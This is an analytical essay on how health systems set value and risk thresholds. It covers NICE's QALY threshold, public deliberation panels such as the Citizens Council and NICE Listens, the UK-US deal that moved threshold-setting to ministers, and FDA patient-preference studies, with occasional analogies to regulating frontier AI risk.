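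The argument for using the general public's values instead is that taxpayers fund the health service, so a representative sample of them should say what it ought to value. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* attributes this view to EuroQol, the foundation that develops the EQ-5D. Another argument is that the public is more impartial, since patients have a stake in how a committee rates their own disease. An influential American expert panel recommended using the general public's values in 1996, appealing to a "veil of ignorance" behind which people choose without knowing which illnesses they will get. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* sets out the panel's reasoning along with the Swedish guideline.

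Adaptation is also an argument against using patients' values. Some patients report a good life because they have built one, and others because they have stopped hoping for much. A health service that relied on the second group's reports would do less for them than it should. A time trade-off cannot separate the two groups because it produces only a single number.

People who live with an illness tend to value it more highly than people who only imagine it, and this has an effect that is easy to miss. Suppose the public values life with a certain disability at 0.4 and disabled people value it at 0.7:

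| Treatment | QALYs gained on the public's value | QALYs gained on disabled people's value |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the disability for one year | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Keeps a disabled person alive for one more year | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Using patients' values would make treatments that save disabled people's lives look better and cures for disability look worse, so a patient group could reasonably support either approach, depending on which treatment it hoped for.

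In *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022) also put the question to 30 members of the public in six focus groups. Participants first guessed how ten years in each of two states of health would affect their lives, and then saw how patients' answers had compared with those of the public. The public had overestimated the effects of physical problems and underestimated those of mental ones. Most participants were surprised that decisions about health care depend on such guesses. One compared it to asking passers-by what a Porsche is like to drive when its owner is standing there. Participants also recognised that patients have interests of their own, and one suggested giving the public half the weight and splitting the rest between patients and carers. The groups were small, and the researchers had shown them the public's mistakes before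 asking their opinion, which probably made them more critical of relying on the public's guesses.

The taxpayer argument seems right about who should set priorities, but it doesn't follow that taxpayers should have to guess what depression is like when patients could tell them. Members of the public could hear from patients before giving their valuations, and Powell's participants favoured informing the public better. Versteegh and Brouwer (2016), in *Patient and general public preferences for health states*, suggest that guidelines could require results based on both patients' and the public's values. A committee would then know when its decision depended on whom the researchers had asked, though it would still have to choose. The worst accidents that people fear from AI would leave no survivors to ask, so any valuation of them would have to come from imagination.

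### The Citizens Council

NICE created the Citizens Council in 2002 to advise it on questions that do not fit into an interview about health states. An outside firm recruited 30 members of the public to reflect the population by age, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics, and they served for up to three years. NHS staff and employees of the medical industry could not join. NICE and its stakeholders, not the members, drew up the first questions at a workshop, and a subcommittee of NICE's board later took over the task.

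The Council usually met for two or three days at a time. At its meeting on severity, which led to *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (NICE Citizens Council, 2008), members received a briefing paper, heard invited speakers, debated the question and filled in questionnaires that tracked their views. Most wanted NICE to take severity into account, but preferred to leave it to the committees' judgement rather than build it into the QALY.

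Two years earlier the Council had discussed the "rule of rescue", the strong urge to save an identifiable person in immediate danger at almost any cost. Most members thought NICE should leave room for it in exceptional cases. NICE declined to adopt such a rule in its 2008 guidelines on social value judgements, saying that its committees also had to consider the anonymous patients who would go without treatment if it did. The Council's advice was not binding, even on a pure value question that NICE itself had asked.

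In November 2008 NICE asked the Council when, if ever, it should recommend treatments that cost more than its threshold. One of its directors reminded members that there would never be enough money for every possible service, according to RxComms' *Is it time for NICE to revise its threshold?* (2009). The members nevertheless found many good reasons for going over the threshold. The NICE Citizens Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) lists them with the number of members in favour:

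| Reason for exceeding the threshold | Members in favour |
|---|---|
| The treatment saves lives | 24 |
| NHS negligence caused the illness | 23 |
| The treatment would prevent more harm in the future | 23 |
| The patients are children | 22 |
| The treatment would have a major impact on the patient's family | 22 |

The list includes more reasons than these five. Each is appealing on its own, but together they cover much of what a health service does, and a threshold with that many exceptions would not limit much. The list also doesn't help a committee decide how much more to pay for a child than for an adult. The health economist Alan Maynard was among those who criticised the Council's conclusions.

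Celia Davies, Margaret Wetherell and Elizabeth Barnett observed the Council's first four meetings for their book *Citizens at the Centre* (2006), which includes the chapter *Reframing citizen deliberation* (2022, online). They found that members at first spent much of their time listening to experts and questioning them, which left little time for arguing with one another. Discussion improved as the organisers used more small groups and concrete cases. Recruiting a cross-section of the public was evidently easier than getting its members to deliberate, which took several attempts.

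### NICE Listens

NICE later closed the Council and in 2021 began NICE Listens, a programme that recruits a new group for each topic. The groups have discussed health inequalities (28 people in 2021), the environment (23 people in 2022) and how NICE should choose its topics (56 people in 2023). Outside contractors run the workshops and draw up recommendations with the participants for NICE's executives and board, but NICE still picks the subjects. Members of the old Council had up to three years to learn how NICE works, and perhaps to start thinking like its staff. The new participants bring an outsider's view, but they have only a few days to learn concepts such as the QALY.

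The 2025 topic was how much priority to give to severe disease. The contractor, The Social Agency, described the dialogue in *NICE Listens* in enough detail to show how deliberation affected people's views. The firm recruited 30 people and paid them up to £375 each. Twenty-three completed all four workshops, which took ten hours in total. They questioned experts who disagreed with each other, met two members of a NICE committee, and then played the part of a committee themselves.

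At the start, many participants readily agreed that NICE should give extra weight to treatments for severe conditions. Hardly any knew that when NICE approves a drug, the money spent on it can't be spent on other patients. Learning this changed many people's minds, and by the end many thought NICE should use the extra weight sparingly, for highly effective treatments. Participants were also surprised and frustrated that NICE could not tell them which services would suffer, and some doubted that it could decide ethically without knowing.

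When participants scored four imaginary treatments for priority, the results did not follow NICE's measure of severity. They gave the highest average score, 8.0, to a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. It was also the most severe of the four conditions by NICE's measure, but the reason participants mentioned most often was that the patients were very young children. A drug for pancreatic cancer came last, with 4.9, although NICE would have given it a severity weight of 1.2. Participants pointed out that most of the patients were over 70 and that the drug would add only two months of life. A treatment for asthma, which would get no extra weight from NICE, scored 7.0, mainly because so many people have asthma.

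Surveys without deliberation have given a different impression. In OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England and Wales*, a representative sample gave priority to patients at much lower levels of severity than NICE requires, which suggests that NICE should be more generous. The Social Agency acknowledges that this is somewhat at odds with what it heard from participants who worried about the patients who would lose out. The two exercises asked different questions, and 23 people cannot represent a population, so the comparison proves little on its own. But support for paying more may plausibly depend on whether people have thought about who would go without. If so, a quick poll on acceptable risk could also be misleading.

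Participants did not agree on the numbers after deliberating. They found the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 arbitrary, and some asked why NICE did not use a sliding scale, but they struggled to suggest alternatives more specific than "higher" or "lower". They were split over whether more treatments should qualify and whether to favour the young. They agreed most strongly that NICE should give extra weight to treatments that stop a condition from becoming severe. Prevention is popular, and participants did not have to say which existing service's budget should fund it.

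The process also had practical limits. Of the 20 people who filled in the final questionnaire, 16 felt they had mostly or definitely had enough information, but one complained that the organisers had simplified the material so much that the hard questions became almost impossible to answer. Only ten expected their views to make a difference to NICE. The results may still have an effect, because NICE is using them to design and interpret a large survey, but for now its committees apply the same weights as before when they consider a drug.

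### Panels in the Netherlands and Canada

The Dutch public had objected to several decisions about what basic health insurance should cover, and existing surveys did not fully explain why. To understand these objections, researchers at Radboud university hospital brought 24 citizens together for the Dutch Citizen Forum, held over three weekends in September and October 2017. *Increasing the Legitimacy of Tough Choices in Healthcare Reimbursement* describes how two moderators took them through eight case studies. One question was whether society should pay for gastric bypass operations (Radboudumc, 2017).

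The participants' task was to propose criteria for including or excluding treatments. Working from cases has an advantage over asking about abstract principles, because someone who believes in paying for everything has to say whether that includes the treatment under discussion. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* also followed eight participants to find out whether their opinions had changed and why. Eight people are enough to learn what kinds of reasons change people's minds, but too few to learn how common each kind is.

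The Canadian example dealt with a narrower question, the funding of expensive cancer drugs. Twenty-four residents of British Columbia met in Vancouver over two weekends in September 2014. A market research company had selected them to reflect the province's census. They made 30 recommendations, according to the results Colene Bentley and her colleagues published in 2018. Participants accepted that money was scarce and that governments had to make difficult trade-offs, and they agreed that a drug's cost should count along with its benefits.

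Both events suggest that ordinary people can accept that a limit will hurt someone, although politicians often assume they cannot. But neither group had any power over funding, and it may be easier to accept a trade-off in a discussion than to deny treatment to real patients.

### The end-of-life premium

The history of one NICE rule gives a more direct test of whether public values influence policy. In January 2009, weeks after the Citizens Council discussed departures from the threshold, NICE told its committees that they could give extra weight to drugs for people with a short time to live. To qualify, a drug had to extend life by at least three months and serve only a small group of patients, who normally had to have a life expectancy of less than 24 months. In practice, a qualifying drug could cost up to about £50,000 per QALY, compared with the usual maximum of £30,000.

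The Council had just backed exceptions for several kinds of treatment, so NICE could claim some public support for flexibility in general. But the pressure for this exception came from an outcry over NICE's provisional rejection of several drugs for advanced kidney cancer, and from a government-commissioned review of patients' access to such medicines. NICE had little evidence at the time that the public valued an extra month of life more for a dying patient than for anyone else.

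Later research supplied little evidence that the public supported a premium for end-of-life treatments. Warren Linley and Dyfrig Hughes published a survey in 2013 in which 4,118 adults in Great Britain divided a fixed budget between groups of patients. The respondents favoured patients with severe diseases and those without other treatments, but did not support a premium for the end of life. Koonal Shah, Aki Tsuchiya and Allan Wailoo reviewed 23 studies in 2018. Eight found evidence of support for a premium and 11 did not, and the results seemed to depend partly on how the researchers framed the choice. This evidence was a weak basis for a rule that let some drugs cost two-thirds more than others, although it did not show that the public opposed the premium.

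In January 2022 NICE replaced the premium with its current severity weights. Its review had found limited evidence that society places a higher value on extending life at the end of life, and stronger evidence that people want to prioritise severe disease. Most participants in the 2025 dialogue thought the new rule was an improvement, largely because it could benefit more kinds of patient. Many also questioned the value of a few extra weeks of life and would have preferred better palliative care. They were unhappy to learn that a third of the cases in which committees applied the new weights still involved terminal or incurable cancers.

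Public values therefore seem to have helped change the rule, but it took 13 years, and they had less effect on the numbers in it. According to The Social Agency, NICE designed the severity weights by taking the extra weight it had been giving to end-of-life drugs and spreading it over a wider range of diseases. The public's preferences were a reason to redistribute the extra weight, but the total amount came from the earlier end-of-life rule, for which NICE had never had good evidence of public support.

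None of these panels set a threshold. The Citizens Council took the existing range as given and advised on exceptions to it. The Dutch and Canadian groups proposed criteria and recommendations for others to apply. In 2025 NICE told participants its threshold so that they could follow the discussion of severity, but discussing the threshold in depth was outside the dialogue's scope.

Some of them raised it anyway. They had learned that committees applied the severity weights in 35% of decisions over two and a half years, and took this as a sign that the ordinary threshold was too low. They also thought it should rise with inflation. Yet many participants worried that patients would lose care so that new drugs could be funded, and a higher threshold would make that worse. With more time and information, they might have resolved the contradiction, or at least decided which concern mattered more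 to them. The last workshop was on 22 September 2025, and ten weeks later the government announced that the threshold would go up.

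## Who has the final say over the threshold?

Until March 2026 the board of NICE had the final say over the threshold, and now ministers have it. The British government promised the United States a higher threshold before it had the legal power to set one, and then changed the law to give itself that power.

NICE had no explicit threshold when it opened in 1999, and its committees judged drugs one at a time. In 2004 it formally adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which matched the pattern of the committees' earlier approvals. The Department of Health and Social Care's impact assessment *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) gives this history and describes the range as a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. The range lasted more than two decades, although Parliament had not voted for it.

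### The deal with the United States

In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs of up to 100% on imported medicines. Under a deal that December, Britain agreed to raise the threshold by 25% and spend more on medicines over the next decade, according to EU Reporter's *NGOs challenge UK-US medicines pricing deal*. In return, the United States agreed to keep tariffs on British medicines at zero for at least three years. The 25% increase applies only to the bottom of the threshold range.

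Ministers could not order the change, because only NICE's board could alter the threshold. The board would have had to justify the change by NICE's statutory duties, which cover health and social care but not protecting exports. So on 9 December, eight days after announcing the deal, the government opened a consultation on regulations that would let the Secretary of State for Health direct NICE to use a particular threshold. The impact assessment, published the same day, mentions the American deal as one example of how ministers might use the power.

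### The consultation

*Changes to NICE regulations* (2025), a consultation document from the Department of Health and Social Care, proposed giving ministers the power to set the threshold. It also proposed that NICE should no longer have to consult anyone on changes to its methods that followed from a minister's direction. Ministers would still be unable to tell NICE what to recommend about a particular drug.

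People had five weeks, including Christmas, to answer three multiple-choice questions. The questions were whether the power should cover only the standard threshold, whether it should apply to all NICE guidance that recommends spending, and whether NICE should be exempt from the duty to consult. There was no question on whether ministers should have the power, or whether £25,000 to £35,000 was the right range. Anyone who objected to the power or the range had to say so in a comment box.

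The department received 203 complete responses and broke them down in its reply, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026):

| Respondents | Opposed applying the power to all spending guidance | Opposed dropping the duty to consult |
|---|---|---|
| 80 professionals, mostly from the public sector | 54 | 61 |
| 76 organisations | 17 | 60 |
| 47 members of the public | 36 | 34 |
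| All 203 | 107 (53%) | 155 (76%) |

The 53% combines groups with sharply different views. Among businesses, which made up about half of the organisations that gave their type, 89% wanted the power to cover all the guidance, often for the sake of consistency. Most professionals and members of the public did not, most often citing political interference and the threat to NICE's independence. There was much less division over the duty to consult, with organisations opposing its removal by 60 to 8. Companies that favour a higher threshold now may still want to be consulted before a future minister lowers it.

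Answers to the remaining question are harder to interpret. Some 57% of respondents disagreed that the power should be limited to the standard threshold, but many of them rejected the power altogether. Others, including some businesses, wanted ministers to have more control. They suggested, for instance, letting ministers make NICE lower its discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future costs and benefits, or count economic effects outside the health service.

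Respondents chose to take part, and the department had emailed a link to 1,450 stakeholders, so the percentages don't measure British public opinion. They do show that the government heard the main objections before it acted, but it concluded that none should materially change its plans. The final power covers only NICE's appraisals of new medicines and other technologies and its separate programme for ultra-rare conditions. The original wording would have allowed it to cover other guidance too.

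The government dropped the duty to consult because, it said, NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number it had no freedom to change. That is logical, but it is also a reason for ministers to consult before they give a direction. The government said only that it intended to engage with interested parties "as appropriate". NICE may still ask for views on how to implement a direction. It had begun to do so in January, before the regulations existed, with a consultation on how to treat drugs already partway through an appraisal.

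### Parliament and the courts

The government used a procedure under which regulations become law without a vote unless either House of Parliament votes to annul them within a set period. UK Parliament's official timeline, *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), shows that a minister signed the regulations on 2 March and that they took effect on 24 March.

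Two parliamentary committees criticised the regulations. A House of Lords committee complained on 17 March that the government had not supplied enough information to make clear what the policy was for and how it would work. In April, when the regulations had been in force for three weeks, a committee of both Houses reported that they made "unusual or unexpected use" of the power under which ministers had issued them. That committee checks whether ministers stay within the powers that Acts of Parliament give them.

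MPs and peers both tabled motions to annul the regulations. The Commons motion (UK Parliament, *Health and Social Care*, 2026) drew signatures from 38 of the 650 MPs, many of them from the governing Labour Party. The period for objections ended on 27 April, and the motions lapsed two days later when the parliamentary session ended. The timeline lists no debate or vote on any of them. Some MPs tried again in June with a motion to revoke the regulations, but the deadline for annulment had passed. That motion drew 18 signatures (UK Parliament, 2026).

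An MP asked the health minister Zubir Ahmed how Parliament and the public would be able to scrutinise changes to the threshold. Ahmed (2026) confirmed in *Medical Treatments*, his written answer of 16 April, that NICE was already applying the new range.

The legal challenge comes from two campaign groups, the patient-led Just Treatment and Global Justice Now. *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (Dearden, 2026) sets out their case. The regulations are secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers granted by an Act of Parliament, and the campaigners argue that ministers used those powers to alter the Act's purpose. The joint committee's criticism gives this argument some support, though the committee did not find the regulations unlawful. The government maintains that it acted lawfully, according to *Activistas presentan una impugnación legal por «apropiación ilegal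 de poder»* (Salud y Fármacos, 2026), a translation of the campaigners' press release.

The groups filed their claim at the start of June. On 3 June, Just Treatment's *Resist Trump's NHS attack* (2026) told donors that the groups were waiting for a judge's permission to proceed to a full hearing. In the autumn, Just Treatment's *Pharma greed kills*, an invitation to a webinar on 4 November, still mentioned the challenge but reported no ruling. If the campaigners win, ministers could lose the power. The court, like a NICE appeal panel, would not decide whether £35,000 is too much to pay for a QALY.

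### The case for letting ministers decide

The government's argument for having power over the threshold is better than the way it used that power. The NHS in England has a legal duty to fund the treatments NICE recommends in its appraisals, normally within three months, so whoever sets the threshold commits a large amount of public money. For two decades, that was NICE's unelected board. The Department of Health and Social Care argued that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, and that this is a public policy question for an elected government. The threshold rests partly on values, and it is hard to see why NICE's board should have a better claim than ministers to choose them.

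Ministers can also weigh things that NICE cannot. A tariff on medicines could reduce employment and the tax revenue that helps fund the NHS, and a drug company may decide where to build a laboratory partly by how a country treats its products. A government might reasonably accept somewhat less health in return for a stronger economy. Governments make that kind of trade-off whenever they set the health budget. If they also make it when setting the threshold, it is better for them to take public responsibility for it than to put private pressure on NICE.

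Inflation is a weaker argument for the rise, because it justifies an increase only if the old range was right. Prices had gone up by well over half since 2004 while the threshold stayed the same. But even adjusted for inflation, Karl Claxton's estimate of what the NHS spends to produce a QALY is below the bottom of the old range.

The Department of Health and Social Care admitted that giving ministers power over the threshold carried two risks. People might see it as undermining NICE's independence, so the department proposed to define the power tightly and keep ministers out of decisions on individual products. Companies might also find Britain less predictable if ministers could change the threshold at will. The department expected changes to be very infrequent, but it proposed no rule to limit how often they could happen.

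Ministers could lower the threshold as well as raise it, but the fear is that lobbying will mostly push it up. A few large companies gain a great deal from a higher threshold and can hire people to argue for it, and they can now take their case to a minister. The patients who would lose care don't know who they are, so they can't organise. An independent board can also give in to pressure, as NICE did when it made concessions to public outcry over cancer drugs. But a board whose duties are confined to health can at least reject an argument about exports as irrelevant, which a minister cannot do.

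### Who gains and who loses

A higher threshold lets NICE recommend drugs it would have refused. It also lets companies charge more for drugs that NICE would have recommended anyway. If a drug gains each patient 0.4 QALYs and a committee will pay up to £30,000 per QALY, the drug can cost at most 0.4 × £30,000 = £12,000 more than current care. At £35,000 per QALY, the maximum is £14,000. If the company charges the maximum in both cases, the NHS pays £2,000 more per patient for the same health gain.

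Suppose the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, a figure that researchers have used to judge NICE's past decisions. For 1,000 patients, the effects of raising the maximum from £30,000 to £35,000 are then:

| Drug, priced at the new maximum | Change in QALYs for its patients | Change in QALYs for other patients | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE would have recommended it anyway, at £12,000 | 0 | −133 | −133 |
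| NICE would have refused it | +400 | −933 | −533 |

This objection follows from Claxton's work, which implied that a threshold of £30,000 was already too high. The size of the loss depends on the £15,000 estimate for a QALY from existing services, and economists at the Office of Health Economics have disputed the methods behind such estimates. For the second drug to break even, that QALY would have to cost £35,000. The first drug causes a loss whatever the QALY costs, because the extra £2,000 gives its patients no additional health benefit. Defenders of the higher threshold would have to find the benefit elsewhere, in avoided tariffs or in medicines that companies develop or launch because of the higher price.

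Sally Gainsbury, an analyst at the Nuffield Trust health think tank, reached a similar conclusion about the deal. According to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*, she said that spending on new branded medicines yields only half the health that the same money would in existing services such as GP care.

Other estimates are much larger. Morning Star's *Campaigners call on Burnham to 'red card' pharma deal with US* (2026) cites British Medical Journal research which found that the deal would divert £45 billion from patient care and lead to 229,000 excess deaths in England, or about one death for every £200,000 diverted. The £45 billion is the total by 2036 and assumes that the NHS gets no additional funding, according to the Workers Revolutionary Party's *The New UK-US Trade Deal Means NHS Must Pay Billions* (2026). Both papers oppose the deal. The estimate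 covers the whole agreement, including the promise to spend more on medicines, so the threshold accounts for only part of it. More funding from the Treasury would spare existing services, but taxpayers would pay for it, and the NHS could still have spent the money on something else.

On the other side, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, the drug industry's trade body, estimated in November 2026 that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The estimate was based on early data, after about seven months of the new range, and the group's members profit from that range. Even if the estimate is accurate, it counts the people who gain but doesn't show how much health each of them gains or how much other patients lose. Still, some of the patients who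 gain can be identified, such as those with HER2-low breast cancer who can now have Enhertu, whereas nobody can point to the particular patients who will wait longer for an operation as a result.

The government estimates that the deal will cost about £1 billion over the current spending period. This does not contradict the £45 billion figure, which covers far more years. The government has refused to publish its full impact assessment, arguing that this could harm policy development, international relations and commercial interests. In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, to investigate. The Nuffield Trust has appealed to force publication, pharmaphorum reports.

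This secrecy damages the government's case more than any of the disputed estimates do. The December 2025 impact assessment gave no figures for costs or benefits, on the grounds that these would arise only when the power was used. Ministers then used the power and withheld the figures. The justification for moving the decision from NICE to ministers was democratic accountability, but voters and MPs can hardly hold a minister to account for a trade-off when they don't know what he gave up.

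### What deliberation could and could not change

Public deliberation had some influence on how NICE applied its threshold, such as which patients should get extra weight, but none on the change in the threshold itself. Two governments settled that change in a negotiation about tariffs. The participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue discussed adjustments to the threshold, but neither they nor NICE turned out to control it.

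NICE's committees remain free to decide on each drug, and a minister cannot order them to approve a product because its maker has promised to build a factory. But a minister who raises the threshold changes the result for many drugs without interfering in any appraisal, so the committees' independence protects less than it seems to. The government went further in July 2026, when it published the Department of Health and Social Care's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026). These goals, which it had agreed with NICE, set out how NICE's work should support the economy.

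A government that set a risk threshold for frontier AI would probably face similar pressure. The companies that want a looser limit are few and rich, their home governments regard them as national assets, and the people whom an accident would harm cannot be identified in advance. An expert body could carry out every assessment impartially and still be applying a limit that ministers had conceded in a trade negotiation. As a modest safeguard, some respondents to the British consultation suggested that the government publish an impact assessment whenever it changes the threshold. For AI, the government would estimate how much extra risk the public would bear under the new limit and publish that estimate before the limit took effect.

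## How has health care set limits on the risk of harm?

The threshold that British ministers now control limits what the NHS pays for health. Health systems also have to limit the risk of harm, for instance when a regulator decides whether to allow the sale of an implant that might kill a few patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs and medical devices, has asked patients how much risk they would accept. NICE has chosen the level of cancer risk at which a family doctor should refer a patient urgently. A committee that advises British ministers has judged how much to spend to protect patients from a rare, fatal infection in donated blood. Of these bodies, only NICE does HTA, and it set its cancer risk level in a guideline for doctors, not in an appraisal of a drug.

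### From choices to a maximum acceptable risk

Few people could say what chance of death they would accept in return for losing weight. Respondents in a discrete choice experiment have an easier task, which is to make a series of choices between two imaginary treatments. The treatments differ in how well they work, how dangerous they are and perhaps how long the effect lasts. For example, one device might take off 10% of a person's weight and kill 1 patient in 10,000, while the other takes off 20% and kills 1 in 1,000. The researchers vary the features from one question to the next and work out from the pattern of choices how much each feature matters to respondents.

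They do this with a statistical model that gives every feature a value. Suppose a benefit adds 0.6 to the value of a treatment, and each percentage point of added risk of death takes off 0.3. These units mean nothing in themselves, but dividing one number by the other gives the maximum acceptable risk, which is the largest added chance of harm that people would accept for that benefit:

0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 percentage points

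In the usual form of the model, the share of choices that go to the treatment, when the alternative is no treatment, is e<sup>V</sup> ÷ (1 + e<sup>V</sup>), where V is the treatment's net value:

| Added risk of death | Net value | Share of choices for the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 point | 0.3 | 57% |
| 2 points | 0 | 50% |
| 3 points | −0.3 | 43% |
| 4 points | −0.6 | 35% |

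The word "maximum" is slightly misleading, because half of the choices already go against the treatment at 2 points of risk, and a third still go in its favour at 4 points. Some of this spread comes from people wavering, and some from differences between bold and cautious people. Researchers can estimate the figures separately for each group. If bolder patients lose only 0.15 per point of risk, they would accept 4 points for the same benefit.

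A regulator can approve an implant whose risks only some patients would accept, because cautious patients can decline it. *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* reports that regulators said they would be willing to approve a product if a study showed that some subgroup of patients would tolerate its risks.

### The obesity device

The FDA's device centre ran its first study of this kind with RTI Health Solutions, a research company (RTI International, *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision*). Ho's *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* (2016) calls the study pioneering. The researchers surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual definition of obesity. Respondents chose between weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features.

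The researchers used the answers to build a tool that estimates the smallest weight loss for which a patient would accept a device's dangers, or the highest risk of death a patient would tolerate for a given weight loss. For a device with a 0.01% (1 in 10,000) risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose at least about 10% of body weight and keep it off for five years.

The FDA soon had to consider a difficult case, the Maestro, an implant that sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to block signals between the stomach and the brain, so that the patient feels full sooner. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, a copy of the FDA's data summary, reports a trial that assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham. After a year, the device group had lost 24.4% of their excess weight and the sham group 15.9%. The difference of 8.5 percentage points fell short of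 the trial's goal of at least 10. The trial also aimed for at least 55% of device users to lose a fifth of their excess weight, but only 52.5% did. Serious complications from the device, its implantation or the therapy affected 3.7% of the device group, below the limit of 15%, and nobody died.

The FDA nevertheless approved the Maestro in January 2015. In its statement in Drug Discovery and Development, the agency cited an advisory panel, which had found that the 18-month data supported lasting weight loss and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The agency said it had also considered the survey, which found that a group of patients would accept the risks of such an implant for the weight loss it was likely to provide. RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* concedes that nobody can tell how much the survey influenced the decision.

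The survey and the trial fit together less well than the statement implies. Users of the device started with about 44 kg of excess weight and lost roughly 11 kg, or 9% of their body weight. But people with the sham lost about 7 kg, so the device accounts for only about 4 kg of the loss. The trial also lasted 18 months, not five years, and was far too small to check a risk of 1 in 10,000. Even if the implant killed 1 patient in 100, there would be a one in five chance of no deaths among 160 users. Evidence on a risk as small as the survey's has to come from other sources, such as long experience with similar operations.

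### What the FDA now asks for

In March 2026 the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance on these studies. The FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) announces the new version, which covers more of the agency's decisions, from permitting clinical trials to taking enforcement action against products already on sale. Companies still choose whether to submit a study, and the guidance does not bind the agency.

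*A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes two examples from the guidance. In the first, a manufacturer wanted permission for patients to use its dialysis machine at home without a carer. It surveyed 142 patients with the threshold technique, in which the interviewer changes the risk or the benefit step by step until the respondent's choice switches. The patients were willing to accept the added risk for easier access to treatment, and the FDA cleared the new use. In the second, parents' preferences determined how well a new ear tube for children had to work in its trial.

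The guidance also limits what a company can conclude. A study that leaves out an important benefit or risk may have little value as evidence. Researchers should leave out the product's cost, which the FDA does not consider, although cost is one of the two parts of NICE's calculation. They should also not extrapolate beyond the levels of risk in the survey. For example, if the survey showed respondents risks of up to 3 percentage points, the model could still calculate that a benefit worth 6.0 justifies a 20-point risk of death, even though no respondent agreed to a risk that high.

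The method has spread slowly. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted five completed device decisions that had involved such evidence, and Hogan Lovells still considers the FDA's record of relying on it limited. In February 2026, the FDA published draft international guidance for drugs, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*. European regulators told interviewers that they seldom receive preference studies and do not consider them systematically.

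### How the question changes the answer

One reason for caution is that people's choices depend on how the figures are worded. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and her colleagues asked people to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of being alive after five years, but 10 patients in 100 died during the operation or soon after. When the researchers gave the figures as numbers of survivors, 18% of respondents chose radiation, compared with 44% when they gave the same figures as numbers of deaths.

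Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because respondents may notice that a treatment could kill them but ignore how small the chance is. Suppose they take 0.3 off the treatment's value whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. If the benefit is worth 0.6, researchers who show them only the first figure will estimate a maximum acceptable risk of 2 in 10,000, and researchers who show only the second will estimate 2 in 1,000. The tenfold difference comes entirely from which risk the researchers chose to show. Most people are probably not this insensitive, and researchers can detect the problem by including both levels in a survey. But preferences about rare and terrible outcomes, which regulators would most like to know, are the hardest to measure.

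Researchers can partly check a maximum acceptable risk by measuring it with two methods. *Patient Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatments*, the plan for a European study, describes asking the same population about the same treatment features using a discrete choice experiment and swing weighting, in which people score how much it matters to move each feature from its worst level to its best. If the two methods produce very different maximum acceptable risks, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the figure is more credible, though the way the researchers described the risk could still bias both.

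### The 3% level for suspected cancer

NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated in April 2026), a guideline for family doctors, lists the symptoms that should lead to an urgent referral or scan. For most of these recommendations, the symptoms must indicate at least a 3% chance that the patient has cancer. NICE did not use a survey to set this threshold. Like a capability threshold for AI, it triggers action. It does not mean that a 2% chance of cancer is acceptable, since a doctor can still order ordinary tests or make a routine referral.

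A level of this kind implies an exchange between missed cancers and unnecessary tests. Among patients whose risk is exactly at the level, the numbers are:

| Level for urgent referral | Patients investigated for each cancer found | Of whom without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 3% | 33 | 32 |
| 2% | 50 | 49 |
| 1% | 100 | 99 |

Anyone who thinks 3% is exactly right must therefore think that finding one cancer sooner is worth about 32 urgent investigations of people who do not have it. That is a value judgement, and it covers the anxiety and complications the tests cause as well as their cost.

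The previous guideline had used various thresholds, few of them below 5%. NICE explains that the committee wanted a lower one so that doctors would diagnose more cancers. After considering the expense and clinical drawbacks of referring more people, the committee agreed on 3%. It chose a lower threshold for children and young people but did not specify a figure, and it exempted tests that family doctors can easily order themselves, such as chest X-rays. In its *Appendix B stakeholder consultation comments table*, NICE later described the approach as consensus-based and pragmatic, and said that stakeholders had found it broadly reasonable.

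Pulse's *NICE has missed a key opportunity to improve early cancer diagnosis* complained that NICE's committee had given no cogent argument for a 3% level based on simple combinations of symptoms when more sophisticated ways to assess risk were available. NICE explained why the level should be below 5% but gave much less reason to stop at 3%, and later evidence suggests that 2% would have been affordable. In the 2016 records of about 150,000 patients, 8,576 consultations included features that implied at least a 3% risk of one of 11 cancers. Lowering the level to 2% would have added only 8% to that number, whereas lowering it to 1% would have more than doubled it.

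Patients seem to want testing at even lower levels of risk. In a study published in 2014, Jonathan Banks and his colleagues asked 3,469 people at English general practices to imagine symptoms with a stated chance of cancer, between 1% and 10%, and to say whether they would want to be tested. In the first case they saw, 88% wanted testing. A clear majority wanted it even at 1%, and overall the stated risk made little difference to the answers.

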